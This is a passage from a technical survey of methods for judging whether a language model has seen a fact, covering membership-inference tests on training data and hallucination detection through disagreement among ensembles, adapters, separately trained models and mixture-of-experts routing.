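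Verdicts on single texts are also unstable, which the average does not show. For many texts, the chance of a correct "seen" verdict was close to one half, and a different random seed could flip the verdict. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to have been in training, 713 had been. Half of all candidate texts in this experiment were training texts. If only one candidate in a hundred were, about 2% of the texts above the same cutoff would be training texts.

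Hayes and colleagues then tested whether the model would reproduce the 713 texts by computing the probability that it would continue the first 50 tokens of each with the exact next 50. Even the easiest text to reproduce would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Detecting exposure is therefore different from detecting recall, since a text can evidently leave a measurable trace in a model that is very unlikely to reproduce it.

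Uncertain error rates are a serious problem in court when the owner of a text wants to prove that a company trained on it. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that such a proof requires a known false positive rate, meaning how often the test would flag a model that had not trained on the text. Nobody can measure that rate without knowing the training data or retraining the model. They consider some other methods sound, such as extracting the text from the model or planting "canary" texts in advance. For a canary, the owner can draw one random string from many and publish only that one, then use the unpublished strings to measure how the model responds to text it has not seen.

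### Dates, style and matched comparisons

Before these results, several studies had reported AUROCs of around 0.8 for tests that needed much less compute. Many of these studies used benchmarks that separate seen from unseen texts by date. BookMIA, for example, compares passages from famous older books with passages from books published after 2023, so a test can score well just by distinguishing older prose from newer prose.

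Hallinan and colleagues built a harder version of WikiMIA, the corresponding benchmark for Wikipedia. It compares summaries of the same articles from the end of 2016 and from 2024 or later, which removes most differences in topic. On this set, Yin and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.457 for plain loss and 0.454 for Min-K% with Qwen2-7B, an open model from Alibaba, both slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

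OLMo-Detect gives the most complete picture so far. Shi and colleagues matched the seen and unseen texts, and covered nine kinds of data from three stages of OLMo 2's training: pretraining on a broad corpus, a shorter "mid-training" stage on selected data, and the post-training that turns the model into an assistant. A text counted as unseen only if fewer than 20% of its 13-token sequences occurred anywhere in the training data, and the average overlap was about 5%.

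The researchers ran 15 tests, none of which needs labelled examples, on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives average AUROCs across the four model sizes.

| Test | Pretraining | Mid-training | Post-training | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (as perplexity) | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Loss divided by zlib length | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
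| Average of all tests | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The zlib ratio, one of the oldest and simplest tests, had the best overall score. On pretraining data, the source of most of a model's facts, no test averaged more than 0.61.

Texts from mid-training seem much easier to detect, but Shi and colleagues found that the type of data explains most of the difference. Among the tests that worked reasonably well, purpose-built collections of mathematics problems averaged an AUROC of 0.86, while everything else averaged 0.59. Mathematical content in itself does not explain this gap, since web pages about mathematics reached only 0.57. Repetition does not fully explain it either, since general web pages occurred nine times each in training and scored 0.62, whereas one mathematics collection scored 0.74 with an average of 1.5 occurrences.

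Three other methods learn from labelled examples of seen and unseen texts. The best, a supervised version of an existing test called CAMIA, also reached 0.68 when its examples came from the same kind of data as the texts under test. Its score dropped to 0.61 on kinds of data its examples did not include. The second method scored close to chance, and the third made the tests it was meant to improve slightly worse on average. Larger models were somewhat easier to test up to 13 billion parameters, with little change between 13 and 32 billion.

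When Shi and colleagues dropped the matching, some scores rose and others fell. On web pages about mathematics, the AUROC of plain perplexity rose by 0.29, while that of the zlib ratio fell by 0.31. The largest shift, the 0.42 mentioned earlier, was on the same data for a method called EMMIA. Mismatched groups can therefore make a good test look useless or a bad one look good, so nobody can correct an old benchmark score by subtracting a fixed amount.

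The main patterns also held for OLMo 3 and two unrelated model families. However, the benchmark leaves out the encyclopedia text in OLMo 2's pretraining data because the researchers could find no unseen texts from the same source to compare it with. This omission matters for detecting whether a model has seen a fact.

### From a text to a fact

Even a perfect membership test would detect only whether a text's wording was in the training data, not whether the model had seen the facts in it. Suppose the training data contains Halvorsen's obituary, and a journalist later writes a new article giving the same birthplace. The article would correctly count as unseen in OLMo-Detect if it shared few 13-token sequences with the training data, even though the model had been exposed to the birthplace. Similarly, a revised Wikipedia summary from Hallinan and colleagues can count as unseen while repeating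 facts from the older version.

Predictable sentences cause the opposite error. "He was born in New York" has a low loss whether or not the model has read it, and would have a low loss even if the man had been born in Boston. Similarly, after Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues deleted exact copies of sequences from the training data and retrained their model, it still completed many of those sequences.

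A fact also takes up very little of the text that contains it. In the worked example, a tenfold rise in the probability of "Tromsø" lowered the average loss of a six-token sentence by 0.38. In a 600-token obituary, the same rise would lower it by 0.004, too little to distinguish from ordinary differences in style. Tao and Shokri (2025) show in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* how an average can mislead. They scored every token separately in texts containing private details such as telephone and passport numbers. The two texts with the highest average scores, 0.45 and 0.44, averaged only 0.24 and 0.18 on the private details, so most of what the model had memorized was the surrounding text.

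One could run the test on only the token that states the fact, measuring how probable "Tromsø" is after "Halvorsen was born near". But this requires already knowing the answer, and a high probability could still come from a guess based on her name. Testing the model's own answer does not help much either. If the model replies "Bergen", its loss on that word will usually be low, because a model tends to choose words it gives a high probability.

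Yin and colleagues tested whether detection still works when the wording changes by having another model paraphrase the texts. On BookMIA, the AUROC of Min-K% for Llama 2 fell only from 0.633 to 0.610. This could mean the test responds to content as well as wording. However, the older and newer books still differ in their names and subjects after paraphrasing, so the remaining signal could reflect when the books were published.

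Their own method does better. It trains a copy of the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding continuations of a text's opening that resemble the real ending, on the theory that a text seen in training is easier to recover. On scientific papers from the training data of OLMo 3, its best version scored 0.924 with the original texts and 0.903 with paraphrases, though the unseen papers again had later dates. On the harder Wikipedia set, it scored 0.606 with the originals and 0.566 with paraphrases. A model's parameters may therefore hold more trace of a text than its output probabilities show, but differences in date could have inflated most of the high scores.

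### One detector design for two tasks

In *Beyond Next Token Probabilities*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2026) address exposure and hallucination together. They observe that most tests use only the probability of the token that appears. Such tests cannot distinguish a token with a probability of 0.5 and one likely alternative from a token with the same probability and hundreds of unlikely alternatives. Their detector, a small neural network called LOS-Net, therefore uses the 1,000 highest probabilities at every position, along with the probability and rank of the actual token.

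They train the network separately for each task. To detect contamination, meaning exposure to a given text, the network takes as input the probabilities that the model assigns to that text. To detect hallucinations, which here include any incorrect answer, it takes the probabilities of the model's response. They prove that the network can approximate many existing tests for both tasks, including Min-K%. They claim that one kind of input data and one design serve both purposes, but not that exposure to a text makes an answer true or that a contamination score predicts hallucinations.

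Their experiments could not establish such a link either. The hallucination tests used three question sets. LOS-Net had its highest AUROCs, 0.947 and 0.906 on two models, at detecting when a model misjudged whether a film review was positive, a mistake that has little to do with a missing fact. On questions that require facts, such as who played a role in a film, its scores were between 0.72 and 0.77.

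For contamination, the detector scored 0.89 to 0.96 on BookMIA, well above loss alone on the same models. Bar-Shalom and colleagues put all the passages from each book in either the training set or the test set, so the detector could not succeed by recognizing a book it had been trained on. It could still have learned to recognize older books. A detector trained on one language model often worked on another without further training. This may be because exposure to a text leaves similar signs in different models, or because the seen and unseen texts differ in a way that would affect any model's output.

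They tested transfer between models and between question sets, but not from contamination to hallucination. A direct test of that link would need questions whose supporting texts are known to be in or out of the training data. It could then measure how well each text's contamination score predicts a correct answer from the model.

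## Disagreement among separately trained models

Membership inference needs a text to test, but someone who asks a model for Halvorsen's birthplace has only a question and an answer. A user with several models trained separately on the same data could ask each one and compare the answers. This requires no access to the data, and if the answers are different towns, at least one is wrong.

A neural network starts training with random parameters and usually sees the training examples in a random order. Thousands of pages state the champion's birthplace, so training on them moves a model towards the same town wherever its parameters started. No page states Halvorsen's birthplace, so the model spreads its probability over possible towns based on what it learned from sentences about other Norwegians and other athletes. Differences in the random start can change which town it considers most likely,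 so one model may favour Bergen and another Trondheim.

The models can also make the same guess. All of them were trained on text that describes Bergen as a large Norwegian city, and if that outweighs the random differences between them, they will all answer Bergen.

### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) turned this idea into a standard method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They train about five copies of a network on the whole training set, each with its own random starting weights and shuffled data order, and then average the predicted probabilities. An older technique trains each network on a random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. In their experiments, this sampling made the results worse, and random starts and shuffling produced enough variety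 without it.

In one test, networks trained on images of handwritten digits were then shown letters. As more networks were added to the ensemble, the entropy of the averaged prediction rose for letters, but it was low for digits. The networks agreed most about the letter I, which looks like the digit 1. Networks can therefore agree about an unfamiliar input if it resembles something familiar, as Halvorsen's name resembles those of other Norwegians.

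Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, investigated why random starts work so well. Many sets of parameters fit the training data, and different random starts tend to lead to sets that make different predictions on other inputs. Popular methods that train one network and then vary its parameters mostly stay close to a single solution, and none that Fort and colleagues tested produced predictions as independent of one another as random starts did.

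### Variance and mutual information

The simplest measure of disagreement is the variance of the probability that the ensemble members give to one answer. For *M* ensemble members, where *pₘ*(*a*) is the probability that number *m* gives to answer *a* and *p̄*(*a*) is the average of these probabilities, it is

Var(*a*) = (1/*M*) Σ (*pₘ*(*a*) − *p̄*(*a*))²

Variance covers one answer at a time. A second measure covers all possible answers together by splitting the entropy of the averaged prediction into two parts:

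H(*p̄*) = (1/*M*) Σ H(*pₘ*) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the ensemble members' own predictions. The remainder, I, is the mutual information, or how much an answer reveals, on average, about which ensemble member gave it. If all members make the same prediction, an answer reveals nothing about its source and I is zero. Many researchers treat the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

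Suppose four ensemble members choose between two birthplaces for Halvorsen, Bergen and a village near Tromsø. The entropies are in bits.

| Ensemble | Probabilities for Bergen | Variance | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Split | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Unanimous | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

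In the split ensemble, the probabilities for Bergen average 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each member is nearly certain, with an entropy of −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01, or about 0.08 bits. The difference of 0.92 bits is the mutual information. The undecided ensemble has the same total entropy, so only the decomposition or the variance distinguishes it from the split ensemble. For the unanimous ensemble, every measure in the table is close to zero, even though its members share the same error about Halvorsen.

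The undecided ensemble is harder to interpret, because four well-informed models would give the same 50/50 split if asked to name a founder of a company that has two. For Halvorsen, the models could all give 50/50 without having learned the fact, because about half of the comparable athletes in their training data came from each place.

The problem is extreme for the ideal model that Kalai and colleagues describe, which treats all 365 dates as equally likely when it has not seen a person's birthday. Several copies of it would assign identical probabilities to the dates, so the mutual information would be zero. The total entropy would be log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, and would be the better familiarity signal. Disagreement reveals a missing fact only when the ensemble members favour different guesses, so at least some of them must give a guess more probability than the evidence supports.

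### What changes when the output is text

The formulas above require a fixed list of possible answers, which open-ended text does not have. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, extended the decomposition to outputs generated token by token. They trained ten models to translate English into German, ten to translate it into French, and six to transcribe speech. The models in each group differed only in their random initialization.

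Computing the entropy of a whole answer exactly requires the probability of every possible sequence of tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. Malinin and Gales instead used only the few most probable outputs they found with the ensemble, and either scored each output as a whole or averaged the scores of its tokens. They also divided by length, because a long output otherwise accumulates more uncertainty than a short one.

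They introduced a variant called reverse mutual information. Ordinary mutual information measures how far each ensemble member's prediction is from the average, weighting each answer by that member's own probability for it. The reverse version weights each answer by its average probability instead. It is 2.33 bits for the split ensemble above, compared with 0.92 for ordinary mutual information, because it becomes large when a member gives only 1% to an answer that others favour. It also needs only outputs that the ensemble has already produced together, whereas the exact mutual information of whole outputs needs separate samples from every model.

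In one experiment, the English-to-German models received ordinary English sentences and four kinds of unusual input. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each unusual kind from the ordinary sentences.

| Unusual input | Total uncertainty | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of spoken English | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| English with the words in random order | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
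| French | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| German | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

When the input was French or German, the models copied its words to the output with high confidence. Their total uncertainty was therefore lower than for ordinary English, and a detector based on it did worse than guessing. The models still disagreed enough to reveal many of these inputs. But the result depended on how the researchers combined the models. When they averaged the probabilities of whole translations instead of averaging at each token, the AUROC of mutual information for French fell from 0.65 to 0.23, while the AUROC of reverse mutual information stayed at about 0.8.

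Disagreement was less useful than total uncertainty for finding bad translations of ordinary sentences. On a scale from 0% (no information) to 100% (a perfect ordering by quality), total uncertainty reached 45.8% for German and the best measure of disagreement reached 28.9%. Malinin and Gales scored quality by overlap with a reference translation, which penalizes good translations that use different words, but total uncertainty also did better on speech, where each recording has one correct transcript. Disagreement was therefore a better guide than the output's probability to whether an input was familiar, but a worse guide to whether the output was right.

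Translations stay close to their source sentence, but answers to a question can take many forms. Suppose that all four ensemble members give Bergen as Halvorsen's birthplace. Two are nearly certain to start their answer with "Bergen" and the other two with "She", as in "She was born in Bergen". The mutual information at the first token is about 0.92 bits, even though all four answers name the same place. Comparing answers by meaning avoids this problem. This involves collecting several answers from each ensemble member, grouping those that name the same place, and applying the formula to the share of answers in each group.

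Comparing predictions token by token can also hide a disagreement. When the ensemble members score a text that already reads "She was born in Ber", they will all predict "gen", including those that would have named Trondheim. Most of the uncertainty occurs where the possible answers diverge. In an example from *Hallucination Detection in LLMs* (Arteaga, Schön and Pielawski, 2024), a model invented a name seven tokens long. The entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction was 2.02 bits at the first token, 0.03 and 0.56 at the next two, and zero for the rest.

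Averaging over a long answer weakens this signal, as it does the loss signal in membership inference. A disagreement of 0.92 bits at the birthplace adds only about 0.0015 bits per token to the average over a 600-token biography. A detector would need to score each claim separately to find the invented birthplace.

### Adapters on one base model

An ensemble of ten leading language models would require ten of the most expensive training runs in the industry, so researchers have looked for substitutes that need only one. Some researchers look inside a single network. For example, *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) proposes that disagreement among experts might stand in for disagreement in an ensemble. Other researchers make several variants of one trained model.

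Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to make such variants. It freezes a large matrix of parameters *W* and trains only a correction *BA*, the product of two narrow matrices, so that the model uses *W* + *BA*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Each member of a LoRA ensemble has its own correction, called an adapter, and all members share the same base model.

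Arteaga and colleagues further reduced the computing resources needed by training one adapter for the whole ensemble and merging it into the base model. Each ensemble member multiplied the shared parameters, entry by entry, by its own matrix built from two vectors. Four ensemble members based on Mistral 7B, a small open model, fit on a single graphics processor. They computed the total entropy and its two components, and trained simple classifiers to predict from these values whether an answer was a hallucination. They compared this method with a LoRA ensemble and with repeated answers from one model, and reported the accuracy of the best of five classifiers.

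| Method | Unfaithful answers | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Shared adapter, four ensemble members | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| LoRA ensemble, four adapters | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Four repeated answers from one model | 92.1% | 69.6% |

The first column has little to do with facts missing from the training data. The models were given a passage and a question and told to reply "I don't know" if the passage did not contain the answer. All the test questions were unanswerable, and any reply other than "I don't know" counted as a hallucination. Reading the reply would have been enough to classify every case correctly.

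The factual errors are wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many school and university subjects. The shared-adapter ensemble answered 56.7% of these questions correctly, so a detector that accepted every answer would be right about 57% of the time. The 68.0% result is a modest improvement on that, and slightly lower than the result from repeated answers by a single model. The LoRA ensemble's errors were easier to detect, but it answered only 44.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 56.3% for a single fine-tuned model. Arteaga and colleagues suspect that the strong regularization they used made the adapters more varied but the answers worse.

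When the researchers trained the models only on answerable questions and tested them on unanswerable ones, every method fell to between 62% and 63%. They had expected factual errors to be associated with epistemic uncertainty in particular, but concluded that their ensemble members were not diverse enough to test this.

Adapters are likely to lack diversity on missing facts because they all start from one set of parameters that already favours a particular guess. The base model learned nearly all its facts before anyone attached an adapter. If its training data never mentioned Halvorsen, no ensemble member was trained on any text about her, and a few thousand quiz questions will not supply her birthplace. Models trained separately on the same data would also lack this fact, but they would form their guesses independently. With adapters, if the base model gives Bergen 80%, small corrections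 trained on other questions may leave it near 80% in every ensemble member.

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained groups of small character-level models that shared the first part of their training and then continued with the data in different orders. The later the models separated, the less they disagreed, and the decline followed a power law. The researchers conclude that methods that vary a model only late in training, including LoRA ensembles, produce much less diversity than fully separate runs.

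Another approach trains several small models to imitate a large one and uses their disagreement to estimate the large model's uncertainty. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports that models with 1 billion parameters can do this for one with 8 billion, and that the resulting scores are competitive with other methods of detecting hallucinations. The method trains each imitator on different data, because imitators that differed only in their random starts converged on the large model's average behaviour and almost stopped disagreeing. Random starts were enough for the deep ensembles of 2016, probably because those classifiers were trained on single labels, which constrain a model much less than a large model's predictions do. Imitators also learn from the large model's guesses, so if it confidently places Halvorsen in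 Bergen, they may do the same.

### Noise and dropout

Researchers can also vary a trained model without further training. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) added small random numbers to the activations in a model's upper layers while it wrote an answer. They kept the same numbers throughout each answer and drew new ones for the next, so each answer came, in effect, from a slightly different model. They collected ten answers to each question, computed the entropy of the final answers, and counted the question as a hallucination if most of the ten were wrong.

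They compared this with ten answers from the unchanged model, which varied only because tokens were chosen at random. The table gives AUROCs for question sets on grade-school mathematics, common sense and trivia.

| Model | Mathematics, without and with noise | Common sense, without and with noise | Trivia, without and with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.514, 0.571 | 0.590, 0.617 | 0.687, 0.694 |
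| Phi-3 mini | 0.659, 0.725 | 0.751, 0.766 | 0.820, 0.820 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.781, 0.813 | 0.730, 0.750 | 0.776, 0.794 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.716, 0.761 | 0.706, 0.716 | 0.740, 0.751 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.772, 0.793 | 0.676, 0.691 | 0.734, 0.751 |

Noise helped most in mathematics, where it raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.07. On trivia, where a missing fact is the most likely cause of an error, the gain was between zero and 0.02. This suggests that noise mainly reveals fragile reasoning. A slight change in the activations can cause an error at many points in a calculation, but a guess about a birthplace may stay the same whether or not the model has read the fact. Liu and colleagues describe the variation from noise as epistemic and the variation from random token sampling as mainly aleatoric. The two were only moderately correlated across the mathematics questions (0.58).

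Dropout is an older way of getting several predictions from one network. It randomly switches off some of the network's units, normally only during training. If it stays on afterwards, each pass gives a slightly different result. In the experiment with digits and letters, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the network with dropout was highly confident about some of the letters, and that its uncertainty grew more slowly than a deep ensemble's as they added predictions.

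In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained a separate classifier to decide whether a response is faithful to a source text, and averaged its predictions over 20 passes with dropout on. This raised its accuracy from 91.3% to 93.2%, but its AUROC barely changed, from 0.977 to 0.978. Averaging therefore corrected some predictions close to the threshold but hardly improved the ranking of responses. The variation between passes reflects the classifier's uncertainty about a response, not what the model that wrote it had learned. Without dropout, the same classifier scored close to chance on biomedical claims, with an AUROC of 0.515, and labelled nearly all of them hallucinations.

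### Models from different developers

Models that different companies have already trained can be used as an ensemble without further training. They differ in their data, design and training methods as well as in their random starts, so their guesses can differ for more reasons. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, built teams from a pool of 15 models with 6 to 141 billion parameters, including models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. They collected about 40 answers to each question, divided equally among the models in a team, grouped the answers by meaning and computed the entropy of the group sizes. The most common answer became the team's answer, and a high entropy marked it as a likely hallucination.

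For comparison, each model also generated all 40 answers on its own. The tests covered mathematics, advanced science, eight academic and general subjects, and common misconceptions. Across 586 teams of strong and similarly capable models, the team's AUROC was on average 1.8% higher than its best single model's and 5.6% higher than its median model's. The team beat its best model in 92% of cases. The teams overlap heavily because they all come from the same 15 models, so these results are much weaker evidence than 586 independent trials would be.

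The advantage of comparing models over using the best single model became more reliable as the models got stronger. Till and colleagues suggest that a strong model makes better-informed guesses and so repeats the same wrong answer, which gives it low entropy. A different model is less likely to make the same guess. If this is right, comparing models will become more useful as each model answers the same question more consistently.

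Their score is a total entropy, however, so it does not separate disagreement between models from uncertainty within each one. Suppose four models give ten answers each. The combined count is 20 to 20, and the score is 1 bit, whether every model names Bergen five times and Tromsø five times or two models always name Bergen and the other two always name Tromsø. Keeping a separate count for each model would give a somewhat imprecise estimate of the mutual information without further sampling. With only ten answers each, four models with identical 50/50 probabilities would show about 0.05 bits of mutual information by chance.

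Disagreement in a team of this kind also shows only that some of the models lack a fact, not which ones. If one company's training data included Halvorsen's obituary and the others' did not, its model may give the right village while the rest name Bergen or Trondheim. A weak model can also raise the entropy of the answers to a question that a stronger model answers from good evidence. Till and colleagues tested only questions with a fixed set of options or an answer that a program could check, which made the answers easy to group. Open questions would add mistakes in deciding which answers mean the same thing.

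### The dispute over mutual information

Researchers usually interpret mutual information in the decomposition as a measure of missing knowledge, which the survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) equates with the reducible part of the total uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that mutual information only estimates that part, and often poorly.

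By that paper's definition, the reducible part is the entropy of the present prediction minus the entropy that would remain, on average, after training on unlimited further data:

reducible = H(*p*) − E[H(*p*∞)]

The further data isn't available, so mutual information uses the current ensemble's predictions in its place. In effect, it takes the average entropy of the ensemble members as an estimate of the entropy that would remain. This can fail, as it does for the undecided ensemble, which predicts that a full bit of uncertainty about Halvorsen's birthplace will always remain. Its mutual information of zero implies that there is nothing to learn, even though a single obituary could remove the whole bit.

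The paper demonstrates the error in simple statistical models that allow exact calculation. After only a few observations, mutual information could differ widely from the long-run fall in entropy, and the error shrank as the number of observations rose from 1 to 1,000. This matters for rare facts, about which a model has few observations or none. The paper also cites earlier studies in which assuming that all the uncertainty was reducible would have been more accurate than using mutual information.

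How much uncertainty is reducible also depends on which data would be added. Another trillion tokens about tennis would leave Halvorsen's birthplace as uncertain as before. The paper therefore defines the reducible part only relative to a way of gathering data, a detail the usual decomposition omits.

Mutual information has nevertheless worked better than total entropy for choosing which examples to label next. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* explains this by distinguishing the short run from the long run. In its simulations, mutual information was better at estimating how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters than at estimating how far uncertainty would eventually fall. Someone who selects examples a few at a time needs the first of these estimates.

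Ravanbakhsh and colleagues object to the usual reading for a different reason. They treat any loss above the minimum that a predictor could reach as epistemic, and split it into a visible and an invisible part. The visible part is the loss that pooling the ensemble members' predictions removes, and the invisible part is the loss that remains. For the three ensembles above, with the village near Tromsø as the right answer, the losses in bits are as follows.

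| Ensemble | Average loss | Loss of pooled prediction (invisible) | Difference (visible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Split | 3.33 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| Unanimous | 6.64 | 6.64 | 0 |

The minimum loss is zero because the question has one right answer. The unanimous ensemble has the largest gap in its knowledge, and disagreement among its members reveals none of it. If two founders were equally valid answers, the undecided ensemble would still have a loss of 1 bit, but the minimum would also be 1 bit, so the ensemble would have no gap in its knowledge.

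Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated how the visible and invisible parts of missing knowledge change with model size by comparing public models on web text from August 2026. Some of the models differed only in their random seed. Both parts shrank as models grew, but the invisible part shrank faster. In the Pythia family, a tenfold increase in parameters would reduce the visible part by about 37% and the invisible part by about 48%. If 20% of a model's missing knowledge were visible, about 23% would be visible in a model ten times larger. These estimates depend on the minimum possible loss on web text, which nobody knows exactly.

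They also found that models disagreed more about specialized material, such as chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs, than about general web text, as one would expect if disagreement reflects a lack of exposure. But in their own small models, disagreement changed little with more training data after an early phase, which is surprising because more data is supposed to remove it. Both results are averages over running text, so they do not show how much models disagree about individual facts whose number of mentions in the training data is known.

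Researchers who use the decomposition in practice accept much of this criticism. Kang and colleagues call it a useful framework, but add that nobody can apply it directly because the true distribution of the data is unknown, so ensembles and dropout serve as approximations. A detector can also work without the right number of bits, as long as it scores unfamiliar questions higher, on average, than familiar ones. The translation experiments with French and German input show that disagreement can do this when total entropy fails. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) continues the theoretical argument. For a question with one right answer, high mutual information is good evidence that some of the models lack the fact, but low mutual information can mean that the models all know it, are undecided in the same way, or make the same error.

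## Routing and disagreement among the experts inside one model

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and runs several of them on every token. If disagreement among them meant the same as disagreement among separately trained models, we could tell from one answer that a model had never seen Halvorsen's birthplace in training. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 are based on this possibility.

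### One token through a layer

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a vector of perhaps two thousand numbers, called the hidden state, and every layer updates that vector in two steps. Attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts.

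OLMoE, an open model, has 16 layers with 64 experts each, and each layer uses 8 of its experts per token. The model therefore processes each token with 128 of its 1,024 experts and about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters. The 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 has 30 layers with 128 experts each. Each layer also uses 8 of these per token, plus one extra expert that processes every token.

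Suppose the model has written "Halvorsen was born in" and is processing the last of these words to work out what comes next. The master's thesis *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* sets out what the router does in each layer. It has learned one vector *rᵢ* for each expert *i*, and it compares each of these with the token's vector *h*:

*zᵢ* = *rᵢ* · *h*

The score *zᵢ* is high when the two vectors point in a similar direction. The router turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

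*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*)

It then keeps the *k* experts with the highest weights and, in many designs, rescales those weights so that they add up to 1 again. If *wᵢ* is the rescaled weight and *Eᵢ*(*h*) is the expert's output, a vector as long as *h*, the layer computes

new *h* = *h* + Σ *wᵢ Eᵢ*(*h*), summed over the *k* selected experts

In a hypothetical layer with four experts and *k* = 2, the router might give the experts weights of 0.90, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02. It selects the first two and rescales their weights to about 0.94 and 0.06. The next layer has its own router, which makes a new selection. The model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token only after the last layer.

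### Three things to measure

Router entropy is the entropy of the weights *pᵢ* before selection. For the weights above, it is about 0.61 bits. It is highest when the router gives every expert the same weight. This maximum is 2 bits with four experts, 6 bits with 64, and 7 bits with 128.

Expert similarity compares the outputs of the selected experts. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, which introduces a detector called InnerExpert, defines it with the cosine of the angle between two outputs, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

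similarity = Σ Σ *pᵢ pⱼ* cos(*Eᵢ*, *Eⱼ*), summed over all pairs of selected experts

The paper treats low expert similarity as disagreement, but the value also depends heavily on how sharp the router is, because the sum includes each expert paired with itself and uses the weights before rescaling. In the four-expert layer, the sharp router gives a similarity of 0.90² + 0.06², or about 0.81, even if the two outputs are at right angles. The flat router gives 0.25 even if the two outputs are identical. Expert similarity, as defined, therefore partly measures the same thing as router entropy.

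InnerExpert measures the spread of expert use over the whole answer written so far. For each expert, it adds up the weights the router assigned when selecting that expert, then divides by the total for all experts to get a share *uᵢ*. It summarizes the shares in two ways, as 1 − Σ *uᵢ*² (the Gini impurity) and as 1 / Σ *uᵢ*² (the effective number of experts). These are 0.75 and 4 if four experts have equal shares, and about 0.11 and 1.1 if one expert has 94% and another has 6%.

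### Why experts are not ensemble members

Each member of a deep ensemble learns to answer on its own, and all members learn from the same examples. Training instead adjusts the experts in a layer together so that their weighted sum is useful, without training any single expert to produce that result alone. Each expert also learns only from the tokens the router sends it. The experts can therefore differ because they do different jobs.

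Each expert's output is one term in a weighted sum, not an answer that competes with those of the other experts. Suppose a layer has to add the vector (1, 1) to the hidden state, and two experts each have weight 1/2. Both could output (1, 1), or one could output (2, 0) and the other (0, 2). The cosine similarity between the two outputs is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, but the weighted sum is (1, 1) in both, so everything the model computes afterwards is the same, including the birthplace it names. Mutual information, which measures disagreement in an ensemble, doesn't apply to experts because it requires each member to assign probabilities to the same set of answers, and a single expert assigns none.

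Router entropy has a similar problem, because it measures uncertainty about which experts to use, not about which answer to give. "Halvorsen was born in" calls for a place name whoever Halvorsen is, and her name suggests a Norwegian one. A router could have very low entropy there because it has learned which experts help with Norwegian places, even if the model cannot identify the right one. Its entropy could also be high on a well-known fact if many experts are equally useful for it.

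The comparison with ensembles came partly from work on images. The InnerExpert paper reports that, in a 2025 study by Pavlitska and colleagues, disagreement among experts captured epistemic uncertainty in models that label every part of an image. If each expert produces its own labels, the outputs are competing answers and the ensemble formulas apply directly. The experts in a language model instead produce vectors that the rest of the network transforms further. The InnerExpert paper acknowledges part of this difference in an appendix, where it says that language models do not meet the statistical assumptions that would tie disagreement within a model to missing knowledge. It calls the routing signals "empirical proxies" and relies on the image results to support the connection.

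*Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (Saliencro, Desai and colleagues, 2026) goes further and offers a proof. Its method, CARE, uses small LoRA adapters as experts on top of a frozen model. Standard routers use the same number of experts for every token, whereas CARE adds experts in order of weight until their combined weight reaches a threshold, then adds a few more if their outputs differ widely. With a threshold of 0.8, the sharp router above would use one expert and the flat one would use all four.

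One of the paper's propositions has the title "Disagreement is epistemic". Its proof rests on the following equation, where *eᵢ* is an expert's output and *ē* is the weighted average of the outputs:

Σ *wᵢ* ‖*eᵢ* − *ē*‖² = Σ *wᵢ* ‖*eᵢ*‖² − ‖*ē*‖²

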